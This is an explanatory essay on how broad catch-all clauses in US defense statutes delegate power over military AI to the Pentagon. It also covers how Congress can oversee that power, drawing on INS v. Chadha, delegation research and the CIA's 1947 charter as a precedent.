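# Catch-all delegation clauses and congressional oversight of fast-moving AI programs

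## What is a catch-all delegation clause, and how can Congress check its use?

A catch-all delegation clause is a passage in a statute that gives a government agency power over matters the statute does not name. Legislators write such clauses when they expect a field, such as military artificial intelligence (AI), to change faster than they can amend the law. For example, Congress used one in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy. Section 238 of the act for fiscal year 2019 requires the Secretary of Defense to put a senior official in charge of coordinating AI. The official's duties include helping to develop "appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies" for the use of AI "in operational situations". The provision appears in the U.S. Code under *Research and development projects* (2019).

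"Operational situations" presumably include combat, so the passage covers some of the most serious military uses of software. Congress did not specify what the policies should say. The word "appropriate" lets the department set the standard for policies that will govern its own conduct, "other" allows any kind of policy, and "to the degree practicable" weakens the duty. The duty is the eighth of nine items under the heading "Acceleration of development and fielding of artificial intelligence". Section 238 also requires the official to send Congress a study of AI's progress and the department's competitiveness, but the study need not cover the ethics policies.

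The law also defines AI loosely. Congress named five kinds of system and technique that the term "includes", then gave the Secretary a year to write a definition for the department's own use. In his commentary on this definition in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Mark Dalton of the policy institute R Street says he thinks Congress chose comprehensiveness over precision. Because the definition is broad, new techniques will probably fall under at least one of the five headings, but officials can also relabel ordinary automation as AI to get funding for it.

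The Department of Defense now also uses the name Department of War, a secondary designation under a September 2025 executive order, according to *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 (FY26), which became law that December, still uses the older name.

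### Four ways to leave a power open

A statute delegates power when it lets an executive agency decide matters that Congress could have decided itself. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. But as Eskridge and Rao explain in *Article I, Section 1*, the Supreme Court lets Congress delegate widely as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935.

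In the narrow sense, a catch-all is a residual clause, meaning an undefined item at the end of a list. In 2018 Congress told an under secretary of defense to build ties with the commercial technology industry, listed nine existing provisions whose powers the official could use, and added a tenth item, "Such other authorities as the Under Secretary considers appropriate." How much Congress delegates with such a clause depends on the list. The 2018 clause enlarges an official's legal powers. A 2019 definition of "emerging technology", also in the U.S. Code, names eight fields, from quantum computing to biotechnology, and ends with a similar clause, but that clause only widens what a process for updating policy must cover.

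Congress can also grant power by naming a purpose and leaving the means to the agency. The 2019 code lets the Secretary of Defense pay for research that is "of potential interest to the Department of Defense", and the Secretary decides what qualifies. Before Congress rewrote the section in 1993, the standard was narrower, and a project needed a potential relationship to "a military function or operation". A related provision, *Research projects*, section 4021 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, defines a power by what it excludes, letting the department enter into "transactions (other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants)". Officials use this authority for prototypes, and section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, counts as a prototype any "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". Most trials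 of a commercial AI model would fit that description.

A third technique is to order an agency to set standards without specifying what they should contain. One example is the duty to write "appropriate" AI policies. Another is the FY26 NDAA's order for a framework to assess AI models, for which Congress set no performance thresholds. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, find the lack of thresholds partly defensible, because thresholds in a statute might soon be out of date and hard to change. They are more critical of Congress for leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined.

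Finally, Congress can write a specific rule and attach a broad waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service, the same act bars the department from using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, but the Secretary may waive the ban case by case for research, training, evaluation or national security work such as counterterrorism.

Some of these forms are harder for Congress to monitor than others. A waiver is a single act with a date, so Congress can demand notice of each one. Under a grant by purpose, officials simply start another project they consider to be of potential interest, with no separate act to report, and people outside the department may never learn that they relied on the clause.

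### Where a defense program gets its authority and its money

A defense program normally rests on two kinds of law. An authorization creates or permits the program, sets conditions on it and names a sum that Congress may provide. An appropriation provides the money. For example, the 2018 provision on the commercial technology industry allows "up to $75,000,000" out of an amount "authorized to be appropriated", "subject to the availability of appropriations". The under secretary therefore has permission but no money to spend until an appropriations act provides it.

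The House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which write the NDAA, and the House and Senate Appropriations Committees, which write the spending bills, do most of the oversight. Statutes call these four the congressional defense committees, and they usually receive the department's reports. The NDAA matters so much for AI because it is one of the few bills that Congress treats as having to pass every year. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the FY26 act.

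A program can start before these checks take effect. In June 2018 the Pentagon asked to shift $70 million to set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the forerunner of today's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to Sludge's *Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* (2018), the request was a "reprogramming", which moves money that Congress had allocated for a different purpose. Section 238, which set out who should coordinate AI and how, became law two months later, on August 13.

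### The checks

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) defines oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies, programs and policies. For a defense program the main instruments are these:

- Reports. A reporting requirement obliges an agency to send Congress a report, briefing or notice. Some fall due on a set date, while an event-triggered notice falls due each time the agency does a named thing, such as waiving a safety review.
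- Hearings. Committees question officials in person, as a Senate subcommittee did in March 2019 with the director of the Joint AI Center and two other Pentagon technology officials, in the hearing that the U.S. Senate published as *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019). The watchdog group POGO, in POGO's *7 Ways Congress Should Sharpen Its Oversight in 2026* (2026), observes that sustained oversight hearings have become less frequent.
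- Audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body that works for Congress. In prototype deals worth more than $5 million GAO can usually examine the company's records, but under section 4022 the contracting agency can waive that right if it first tells Congress and GAO why.
- Inspectors general. These officials investigate waste, fraud and abuse from inside the departments.
- Independent weapons testing. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational testing office) judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, separately from the people who build and buy them.
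- Funding limitations. Congress withholds part of a program's money until the agency meets a condition. In the FY26 NDAA it did this to a project for joint command and control, until the Secretary supplies a framework for measuring the project's progress.
- New legislation. Congress can narrow or repeal a power, or give it a sunset, a date on which it ends unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 offers a fast track for overturning agency regulations, though an internal policy on weapons probably falls outside it.
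- Courts. Someone whom a decision harms can ask a judge to rule that the agency went beyond its statute, or that the statute gave away too much.

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided oversight into "police patrols", in which Congress looks for problems itself, and "fire alarms", in which Congress responds to complaints from citizens, interest groups and the press. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the fire alarm with the 2014 scandal over waiting times at veterans' hospitals, which journalists and an inspector general exposed before Congress investigated and legislated. Fire alarms depend on outsiders who can see what is happening. Veterans knew they were waiting, but few people outside the Pentagon can notice that a targeting model performs badly, and those inside often cannot discuss it. Secrecy has complicated military oversight from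 the start. When the House opened what is generally considered the first formal congressional investigation of the executive, into an army defeat in 1791, President Washington handed over the papers but concluded that he could refuse any whose disclosure would injure the public. Oversight of defense AI therefore depends heavily on police patrols, in the form of reports and audits that Congress orders in advance.

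### Why Congress cannot simply overrule an agency

For about fifty years Congress had an easier check than any of these, the legislative veto. It let Congress cancel a particular decision an agency had made under a delegated power by passing a resolution that never went to the president. Often one chamber could do this alone. By the mid-1970s Congress had put 295 such procedures into 196 statutes, according to a count quoted in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court case that ended the practice.

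Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born man with a British passport, had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972. The Attorney General could suspend the deportation of a person of good character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship if deported, but had to report each suspension to Congress, where either chamber could veto it. An immigration judge suspended Chadha's deportation in June 1974. On December 16, 1975, three days before the time for a veto ran out, the House vetoed the suspension for Chadha and five others, without debate or a recorded vote, on a resolution that had not been printed for members.

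The Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. The Teaching American History edition of *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* (1983) presents the split as a contest between constitutional form and practical need. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that an act is lawmaking if it changes the legal rights of people outside Congress. The House's resolution did so because it required the Attorney General to deport Chadha, who would otherwise have stayed. Under the Constitution, both chambers must pass a law and present it to the president, whose veto they can override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The House had acted without the Senate or the president. Burger was willing to concede that the legislative veto was useful, but he held that its usefulness did not make it constitutional.

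Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that without the legislative veto, Congress faces a "Hobson's choice." It can keep its power and attempt the hopeless task of writing every detail into law, or give that power to agencies and lose control over how they use it. Duncan (2021), a legal blogger who sides with the majority, quotes the passage and responds that the constitutional text outweighs Congress's judgment about what is useful.

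The justices left the rest of the immigration statute in force. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that Congress would keep its oversight because the Attorney General would still report every suspension to Congress, but only "the passage of a bill to the contrary" could now reverse one. Similarly, Congress may know all about a Pentagon decision under a catch-all clause and still need a new law to undo it, and a president who backs the department can veto that law. If every member votes, an override takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators. Under a one-chamber veto, a simple majority in either chamber would have been enough. Neomi Rao, a federal appeals judge, argues in her part of Eskridge and Rao's commentary that Congress has in any case shown little inclination to take back powers it has given away.

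Annual spending and defense policy bills somewhat improve Congress's odds of restricting the department. The department needs new appropriations every year, so a single chamber can refuse to pass a spending bill. A restriction in the NDAA is also harder to veto because it comes with hundreds of provisions that the president wants to sign. New defense restrictions therefore tend to be clauses in the next annual bill, which can be most of a year away.

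### What keeping up means

Oversight keeps up with a program when Congress learns of a decision in time to change it, has the expertise to judge it, and can act on what it learns. All three conditions have to hold for the same decision.

The condition on timing is fairly easy to test by comparing dates. Under section 4022, the department must notify the defense committees at least 30 days before it uses its prototype authority for a deal above $500 million. For a follow-on production deal above $100 million, the notice is due at the time of the award. The FY26 NDAA gives the department 30 days to tell the committees after it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Of these, only the notice on the largest prototypes gives Congress time to object before the deal is signed. After a late notice, Congress may still be able to stop a weapon that the department has approved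 and not yet used, but it can change less with each week that passes.

Expertise is harder to measure. Congress can have experts on its own staff or rely on GAO and the weapons testers, but someone has to know enough about an AI system to tell a sound test from a poor one. To act, Congress needs the votes and a bill or budget to attach its decision to.

The House's treatment of Chadha shows that some of these conditions can be met without the others. In 1975, the House had timely notice and a veto it could use alone, but it decided six people's deportations on the word of one subcommittee chairman.

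## Why does Congress grant powers it does not define, and what happened when it did so for the CIA?

When members of Congress rule on single cases, as the House did with Chadha, they usually know less than the officials they overrule. Supporters of broad delegation rely heavily on this argument, while critics worry about how officials use their freedom, especially in secret programs. Political scientists have tested parts of both positions using decades of statutes. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has worked since 1947 under a catch-all clause much like the ones Congress now writes for military AI.

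### The case for adaptability

Commentators who doubt that Congress can write detailed laws note that it employs at most a few thousand staff, while federal agencies employ more than two million people, according to Bull (2025) in *The Once and Future Legislature*. Staffing is not the only problem, because even an expert committee must send its bill to the full chamber, which may rewrite it (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999, *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*). Members therefore have less reason to master a subject. An agency can act on what its experts find without waiting for a vote.

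Detailed rules also become outdated. In a hypothetical from Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999), Congress writes a limit of one part per million for airborne benzene into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, and the Secretary of Labor has to enforce that number whatever later research finds. Open wording can last longer. For example, the Clean Air Act of 1970 told industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide what "best" meant. Epstein and O'Halloran credit that choice with clearing the way for tough standards.

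AI is harder to legislate for than air pollution. Section 238 became law in August 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Detailed rules written that summer would probably have dealt with image recognition and missed systems that write code or carry out long tasks on their own. Fixing them would have required the approval of both chambers and the president and, in practice, waiting for the next NDAA. Meanwhile, an enemy could field a new kind of drone in weeks. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote, warns that legislators who spell out everything leave agencies with "cumbersome, complicated, technically inappropriate structures".

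Their best example of a sensible delegation is airline safety. The subject is technical, Congress and the president both want fewer crashes, and a crash is impossible to hide. Military AI is at least as technical, and nobody in either branch wants weapons that malfunction, but its failures are much easier to miss.

### The case for accountability

The law professor David Schoenbrod, one of the critics Epstein and O'Halloran answer, argues that delegation cuts the link between a legislator's vote and the law that people have to obey. Peter Aranson, Ernest Gellhorn and Glen Robinson argue that Congress prefers to delegate when it can shift more of the blame than of the credit. A member who voted for section 238 can claim to have demanded ethical policies on AI, and can blame the department that wrote them if one later permits something terrible.

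Bull disputes the idea that Congress has no alternative. The publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, favors stricter limits on delegation. Bull examined the statutes behind major regulations issued in 2014 and 2018 and found at least reasonably detailed instructions about half the time. This is weak evidence about defense, because the sample covers rules for the public, and internal Pentagon policies on weapons seldom take that form. Bull also concedes that Congress should rarely set technical figures. Bull proposes that Congress set the goal, say how the agency must weigh it against cost, and perhaps say whom the agency must consult, which would still leave the agency plenty of discretion.

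Critics also doubt that Congress can repair a delegation that goes wrong. Epstein and O'Halloran use the term "bureaucratic drift" for agencies' tendency to move policy away from what the legislators who passed the law wanted. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast showed why a new law usually cannot undo this drift. Their model has two dimensions, but one is enough to show the logic.

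Suppose a scale runs from 0, where a weapon may never choose a target without human approval, to 10, where it always may. The House wants 2, the Senate 4 and the president 8, and they settle on 5 in a vaguely worded statute.

- If the department puts 7 into practice, both chambers want to go back to 5. The president likes 7 better and vetoes the bill.
- If the department goes to 10, all three want a change. But the president will sign only a bill that lands closer to 8 than 10 does, so the chambers can get down to about 6. They cannot get back to 5.

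The example leaves out veto overrides, as McCubbins and colleagues do, and assumes a single round. Congress and the Pentagon deal with each other again over every budget, so officials who expect to face consequences next year may stay closer to 5. Still, the model gives Congress a good reason to build in its controls before the agency acts.

Drift is worse where mistakes are permanent. The Social Security Administration can repay someone whose benefits it wrongly cut, but when a weapon kills the wrong people, the department can only change its rules for the next case. Many units may run the same software, so one fault can cause the same error in several places before anyone in Washington hears about the first one.

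### When Congress delegates, and how much

Epstein and O'Halloran compare delegation to a firm's choice between making a part and buying it. Legislators want to be reelected, so they write the details themselves when doing so wins votes and leave them to agencies when the work is hard and the rewards are small. Tax law is detailed because a tax break for a particular industry earns gratitude, whereas few voters reward a member for a well-drafted safety standard.

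To test this, they coded 257 major laws from 1947 to 1992. For each law they took the share of major provisions that delegated power to the executive. They then checked which of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, spending limits and reporting requirements, and reduced the delegation share in proportion:

discretion = delegation share × (1 − constraints present ÷ 14)

A law that delegates in 40 of its 100 provisions and contains seven of the constraints scores 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.20. The average score was 0.18. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, and only nine scored above 0.5. Discretion was about four percentage points lower when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, and it was higher in more complex policy areas. Epstein and O'Halloran conclude that Congress delegates moderately and with constraints, which is a fair answer to the charge that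 it has given up its power wholesale.

The index counts only the constraints written into a law, though, so a law whose mandated report nobody reads scores the same as one whose report leads to hearings. About 55 percent of the laws contained reporting requirements, but only 7 percent provided for review by someone outside the agency, such as an audit by GAO.

In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran show that laws from the House Armed Services Committee delegated more than those from any other committee. They explain that Congress has usually left the details of defense to the executive so that decisions are unified, and that the executive has built up expertise as a result. In their article they add that defense has "only a political downside" for legislators, because bad defense policy can be disastrous and good defense policy wins few votes. Congress may therefore delegate most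 where mistakes do the most harm, for reasons that have little to do with how well the agency will perform.

Congress drafts defense laws carefully when they affect voters directly. In 1988 it assigned military base closures to a twelve-member commission. At most half the commission's staff could have worked for the Defense Department, and each closure had to pay for itself within six years. The Secretary had 15 days to accept or reject the whole list, after which Congress had 45 working days to block it. The commission recommended closing 86 bases, and a motion to stop it failed overwhelmingly in the House. Closures eliminate jobs in members' districts, while a weak test standard for a targeting model does not. Lavertu (2013) found the same pattern across significant statutes from 1947 to 1992. By one measure, statutes on issues that draw little public attention had 48 percent more delegating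 provisions than those on issues that draw a lot. Public attention predicted delegation far better than conflict between the branches did.

Other comparisons suggest that vagueness is partly a choice. In *Deliberate Discretion?*, Huber and Shipan (2002) compared legislatures that wrote very different laws on the same problem. Ireland, for example, passed a precise law against sexual harassment, while Germany passed an ambiguous one. American states differed in the same way when they rewrote their rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, in the mid-1990s. Huber and Shipan found that the political and institutional setting significantly affected how legislators drafted these laws. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, which applies text analysis to state laws, finds that legislatures delegate more to governors when one party controls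 both branches. The difficulty of AI as a subject therefore cannot fully explain why a legislature would leave a power over it undefined.

### Control by procedure, and the problem of secrecy

Congress can leave the substance of a policy open and still regulate how the agency decides. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that procedural rules steer agencies toward what the enacting majority wanted, even if no member of Congress is watching. In 1977, for instance, Congress made the EPA keep a fuller written record for its air pollution rules and explain its reasons more clearly. Companies and environmental groups could then use the record to object to the rules.

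In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Schwartz described "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress waits for complaints about an agency. Procedures like those in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 make this possible. According to McCubbins in *Abdication or Delegation?*, the Act requires agencies to announce that they are considering a policy, take comments from anyone interested and connect their decision to the evidence. Relying on complaints takes legislators little effort, and a member who fixes a constituent's problem gets the credit. An inspection, or "police patrol", may turn up trouble that no voter cares about.

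Using procedures to control agencies does not always work as intended, even when the process is public. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined the comment process when Medicare changed how it paid doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was supposed to benefit.

Military AI lacks many of the usual checks on delegated power. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military functions from its notice and comment rules, so the Defense Department can write a policy on autonomous weapons without consulting anyone outside it. Operators and analysts risk prosecution if they disclose secrets, contractors risk losing business, and people living near a target have no representative in Congress.

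Secrecy also makes it hard to interpret the absence of complaints. Epstein and O'Halloran describe a problem that Barry Weingast and Mark Moran identified in the 1980s. If Congress rarely punishes an agency, the agency may be ignoring Congress, or it may fear Congress so much that it always complies. Complaints from interest groups help distinguish the two cases when a program is open, but when it is classified, a long period without complaints is almost no evidence either way.

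Leaks, inspectors general or employees of the companies involved can still alert Congress to problems in secret programs, but these warnings often come late, as they did with the CIA.

### How a catch-all clause became a license for covert action

In January 1946 President Truman issued a directive setting up a small intelligence group to coordinate the work of other departments and take on further functions that he and his senior officials might assign. Congress replaced the group with the CIA in the National Security Act of July 26, 1947. The act gave the agency a short list of duties. Under the last item, the National Security Council, a body of senior officials under the president, could from time to time assign it "such other functions and duties related to intelligence" that affected national security. Congress kept the directive's wording for this clause almost unchanged. The CIA reprints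 both texts in *Central Intelligence Origin and Evolution* (2001).

Clark Clifford, who helped write the act, later told a Senate committee that Congress had kept it general because it was the first law of its kind. "We were blazing a new trail," he said. The report of that committee, led by Senator Frank Church, *The Foreign and Military Intelligence Operations of the United States*, found that nothing in the act explicitly allowed the CIA to collect intelligence or to interfere secretly in other countries. Successive presidents used the "elastic phrase" to move the agency into spying, covert action and paramilitary operations.

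The CIA's catch-all clause could fairly easily be read to cover spying. The Rockefeller Commission's *The Sources of CIA Authority*, part of a separate inquiry ordered by the White House, concluded that Congress had expected the CIA to take part in all aspects of foreign intelligence, including collection. Sabotage and coups are much harder to describe as functions "related to intelligence". Yet officials took up this work almost at once. Fearing that communist parties would win elections in Italy and France, they created a covert political office inside the CIA that answered to the State and Defense Departments. The National Security Council defined the agency's role in secret directives, which became known as its "secret charter".

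Congress knew little about the results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018), it had no advance knowledge of the 1953 coup that the CIA organized in Iran. It also did not know about the U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union until the Soviets shot one down in 1960.

The government's lawyers nevertheless treated Congress as having agreed to covert action. *Constitutional and Legal Basis for So-Called Covert Activities*, a memorandum of January 1962, noted that the CIA had engaged in propaganda, commando raids, sabotage and support for guerrillas almost from the start, and that Congress had repeatedly funded this work. By October 1975 a legal memorandum, which the CIA keeps with Turner's *Letter to Honorable John McClellan from Stansfield Turner*, listed three independent sources of authority: the president's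 constitutional power over foreign affairs, the 1947 act, and ratification by Congress. In a letter to Church, the CIA acknowledged that several of its documents found no explicit authorization for covert action in the act.

The ratification argument is nearly circular. Congress hid the CIA's money inside the budgets of other departments, so most members could not have known what they were funding and could not object to it. The lawyers then treated the lack of objection as consent.

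### Three reforms in 44 years

The first reform came in 1974, 27 years after the act. The press had exposed the CIA's surveillance of the movement against the Vietnam War, and the agency's covert war in Laos had become known. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment barred the CIA from spending appropriated money on a covert action until the president found that the operation was important to national security. The president also had to describe each operation to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the statute did not define (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

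In January 1975 the Senate created the Church Committee, gave it subpoena powers and told it, among other things, to consider whether the intelligence agencies needed new legislation. The committee said it was the first in the history of congressional oversight to see the National Security Council's records. After 15 months, it reported that the government had managed secret intelligence through procedures that were "informal, implicit, tacit". It concluded that this approach was tolerable only while the activities were small or temporary.

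The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Senators drafted a detailed charter for the agencies, but Congress dropped it and passed the much shorter Intelligence Oversight Act in 1980. Part of the pressure for the act came from the executive branch, which complained that Hughes-Ryan spread secrets across as many as eight committees. The act cut these to the two intelligence committees and required agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned operations. In extraordinary circumstances, however, the president could limit notice to eight congressional leaders. A president who gave no advance notice had to inform the committees afterwards, again "in a timely fashion".

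Within six years, that phrase had failed to keep Congress informed. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a finding to retroactively cover the CIA's part in an arms shipment to Iran. In January 1986 he approved secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Members learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them. Justice Department lawyers argued that the law left the timing of notice almost entirely to the president.

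The next reform did not become law until August 1991 because President George H. W. Bush vetoed an earlier version in 1990. According to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*, the act repealed Hughes-Ryan, required the president's findings to be in writing and banned retroactive ones. It also defined covert action for the first time, 44 years after the clause that had permitted it. The definition, which the Congressional Research Service (2013) quotes, covers government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while concealing the American role.

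The act left two gaps. Presidents who give no prior notice need only report "in a timely fashion", and the act excludes "traditional diplomatic or military activities" (U.S. Code, *50 USC 413b*). A secret operation that counts as traditional military activity therefore needs no presidential finding, though the armed services committees may learn of it by other routes. Congress widened the exclusion in the 2019 NDAA, which also contains section 238, by classifying clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities.

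Notice to a few leaders was also a weak check. CIA interrogators began waterboarding a prisoner in August 2002, and the agency told the leaders of the two intelligence committees the following month. The rest of the Senate committee got its first briefing on the program in September 2006, on the day President George W. Bush acknowledged it publicly.

Congress kept the original words throughout. According to the text PolicyRisk reproduces, the CIA may still perform "such other functions and duties related to intelligence", now at the direction of the president or the Director of National Intelligence. Congress added conditions around the clause but never defined what it covers.

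### What carries over to military AI

Clifford explained the 1947 clause by saying that nobody had written such a law before. The same explanation would fit section 238, and it was reasonable in both cases. The problem in the CIA's case came later, when the agency's work became large and permanent and Congress kept the wording of its first attempt. The ratification argument could also return, because Congress votes money for defense AI every year, and a department can point to those votes to defend a doubtful use of its powers.

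The Pentagon is more open to scrutiny than the early CIA was. Congress authorizes its programs annually, which it did not do for intelligence until the late 1970s, and much of the Pentagon's AI spending appears in public budgets. GAO routinely audits the Pentagon, but it stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the agency would not give it enough access. Commercial AI companies also have staff and customers who may object in public, which those of spy equipment makers rarely did. Congress should therefore notice a problem sooner than the 27 years it took with the CIA. But AI systems can change a great deal in a year. If AI law took six years to reform, the shortest gap between the intelligence reforms, companies would have released several generations of models in the meantime.

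The presidential finding, the central device of the intelligence reforms, would only partly work for military AI. A covert action, like a waiver, is a single decision, so the law can require a signature and a notice for it. Approving a new autonomous weapon is also a single decision, and Congress could treat it the same way. But most military AI is not adopted through a single decision. A contractor may update a model, or a unit may start using a planning tool to suggest targets, without anyone regarding the step as a decision that requires approval. Congress would have to define which of these changes count before it could require notice of them.

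## What have statutes on defense AI left to the Pentagon?

Congress has tried several times to specify which military AI needs rules, each time leaving the harder choices to the Pentagon. By 2021 it had amended section 238 twice, and in the FY26 NDAA it ordered new standards for AI models and their security. The largest programs rely on general research and procurement powers rather than any of these provisions, and Congress wrote most of those powers with other technologies in mind.

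### Section 238 and an office that keeps moving

The amendments made section 238 slightly firmer. The original called for ethics policies only "to the degree practicable". The version in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2021 Edition* (2021) drops that phrase but still does not define "appropriate". The ethics duty is now tenth in a list of eleven. The first directs the official to "use the flexibility of regulations, personnel, acquisition" and other policies to get AI into service faster.

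Congress also let the department define the main office covered by the section. The amended text defines the Joint AI Center as the one established by a Pentagon memo of June 27, 2018, "or any successor to such Center". If the department replaces the center, the legal duties pass to the new one without a vote in Congress.

That memo came 47 days before section 238 became law, although the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the center as having been established under that section. The department put the center under its chief information officer and had it coordinate AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. Its early projects included predicting when equipment would need maintenance and helping with disaster relief.

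Congress fixed the center's place in the hierarchy once, for two years. From January 1, 2021, the director had to report to the deputy secretary "without intervening authority." After the two years, the deputy secretary could keep the arrangement by notifying the defense committees, or let it lapse. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks replaced the center with the CDAO and kept the direct reporting line. On August 14, 2025, her successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, effective immediately, according to the CDAO's announcement (2025). The two-year guarantee had expired, so Feinberg could make the move by memo.

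The Congressional Research Service calls the CDAO's move under the department's chief technology officer "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint AI Center, said it signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the arrangement lets the office "move much more quickly". Both men have a stake in how the move is judged, and neither gives a figure that would settle the disagreement.

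Congress can set an official's reporting line by statute. A 2019 law required the department's chief data officer to report through the chief information officer, so in 2021 Hicks could only have that official "operationally aligned" with the CDAO, without changing the formal reporting line. Congress went further for the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Defense officials had reportedly complained that answering to the research and engineering under secretary limited the unit's influence, and the NDAA for fiscal year 2024 made its director report directly to the Secretary. The CDAO now answers to that under secretary.

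The best argument for leaving the CDAO's position open is that the first arrangement was a guess. If Congress had written the 2018 memo into law, AI would have stayed under the chief information officer until both chambers agreed to move it. But Congress keeps giving duties to an office whose rank it does not control. Four months after Feinberg's memo, section 1533 of the FY26 NDAA put the CDAO in charge of a new team to assess the department's AI models.

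### Section 1533 and the meaning of a "major" system

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, orders the Secretary of Defense to create a "cross-functional team" from offices across the department. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models. Congress named the offices that must take part and listed seven things the framework must contain, including testing procedures and security requirements. The eighth item is a catch-all for "such other elements as the Cross-Functional Team determines appropriate".

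Most of the seven name a topic without giving specifics, such as the performance standards, for which Congress set no thresholds. Congress also required "compliance with ethical principles" without naming any, though the Congressional Research Service takes these to be the department's own. The team must also set up "governance structures" and decide how thoroughly to assess a model according to its "ultimate use case-based risk".

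That last phrase presumably means that a model needs less testing when it drafts emails than when it suggests targets. This makes sense because a general-purpose model's danger depends on how people use it. But Congress did not explain how far to trace the use of a model's output. An analyst may ask a model to summarize intercepted messages, and an officer may then choose a target from the summary. The team could class that use as summarizing text or as targeting, and the two would require very different amounts of testing.

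The Secretary must assess every "major" AI system, but Congress attached no consequence to a bad result. Section 1533 does not stop a unit from using a system that fails its assessment or has not been assessed yet.

The definition of "major" has three conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the government rates as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm.
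- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, which covers nearly everything.

Systems that the department uses only for research, development or testing do not count until it deploys them. If 600 clerks use one model to sort sensitive personnel files and 40 analysts use another to pick targets, only the clerks' model is major, even if a wrong target would kill many people. Counting users also suits desktop software better than weapons. One operator who launched a hundred drones running the same model would presumably count as one user.

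Basumallik and colleagues suspect that the excluded systems include the department's own most advanced AI, where stakes may be highest and monitoring hardest. They also find it unclear how far the framework would apply to smaller systems. They accept, though, that such a cutoff is usually necessary. A team that had to assess every AI tool in the department would take years or approve most of them with little scrutiny, and a user count is easy to apply. Congress could have kept the user count and also covered any system that helps select or strike targets, however few its users.

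The advocacy group ARI, which says it helped keep the section in the final bill, argues that the section gives oversight of military AI "a durable institutional footing". The claim has some merit, because although the team ends on December 31, 2030, the Secretary must first name a successor, and the department must report on that successor for three years. But Congress also asked the team for "enablement of the rapid development or procurement" of models, so the people who judge models are also supposed to help the department get them quickly. The CDAO leads the team, and the under secretary who supervises the CDAO has a representative on it.

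Others may fill the gap before the team does. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to revise its purchasing processes within 120 days to bring in the most advanced models rapidly. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether anyone would coordinate that review with the team's guidelines. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the FY27 NDAA also lists an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". If that item stays in the final law, Congress will have ordered a framework for rapid deployment before the framework for assessing models is due in June 2027.

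### Section 1535 and systems that do not exist yet

Section 1535 deals with AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section, which defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. The section creates a steering committee under the deputy secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest officer. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service and four under secretaries.

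Congress specified the form of the work in some detail. The committee must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of its report. The members must write a policy for advanced systems, forecast how the technology and its use by adversaries will develop, and propose ways for people to override AI. The safeguards only have to preserve "appropriate human decision making", and only "to the extent practical". Congress did not require the Secretary to adopt the committee's policy.

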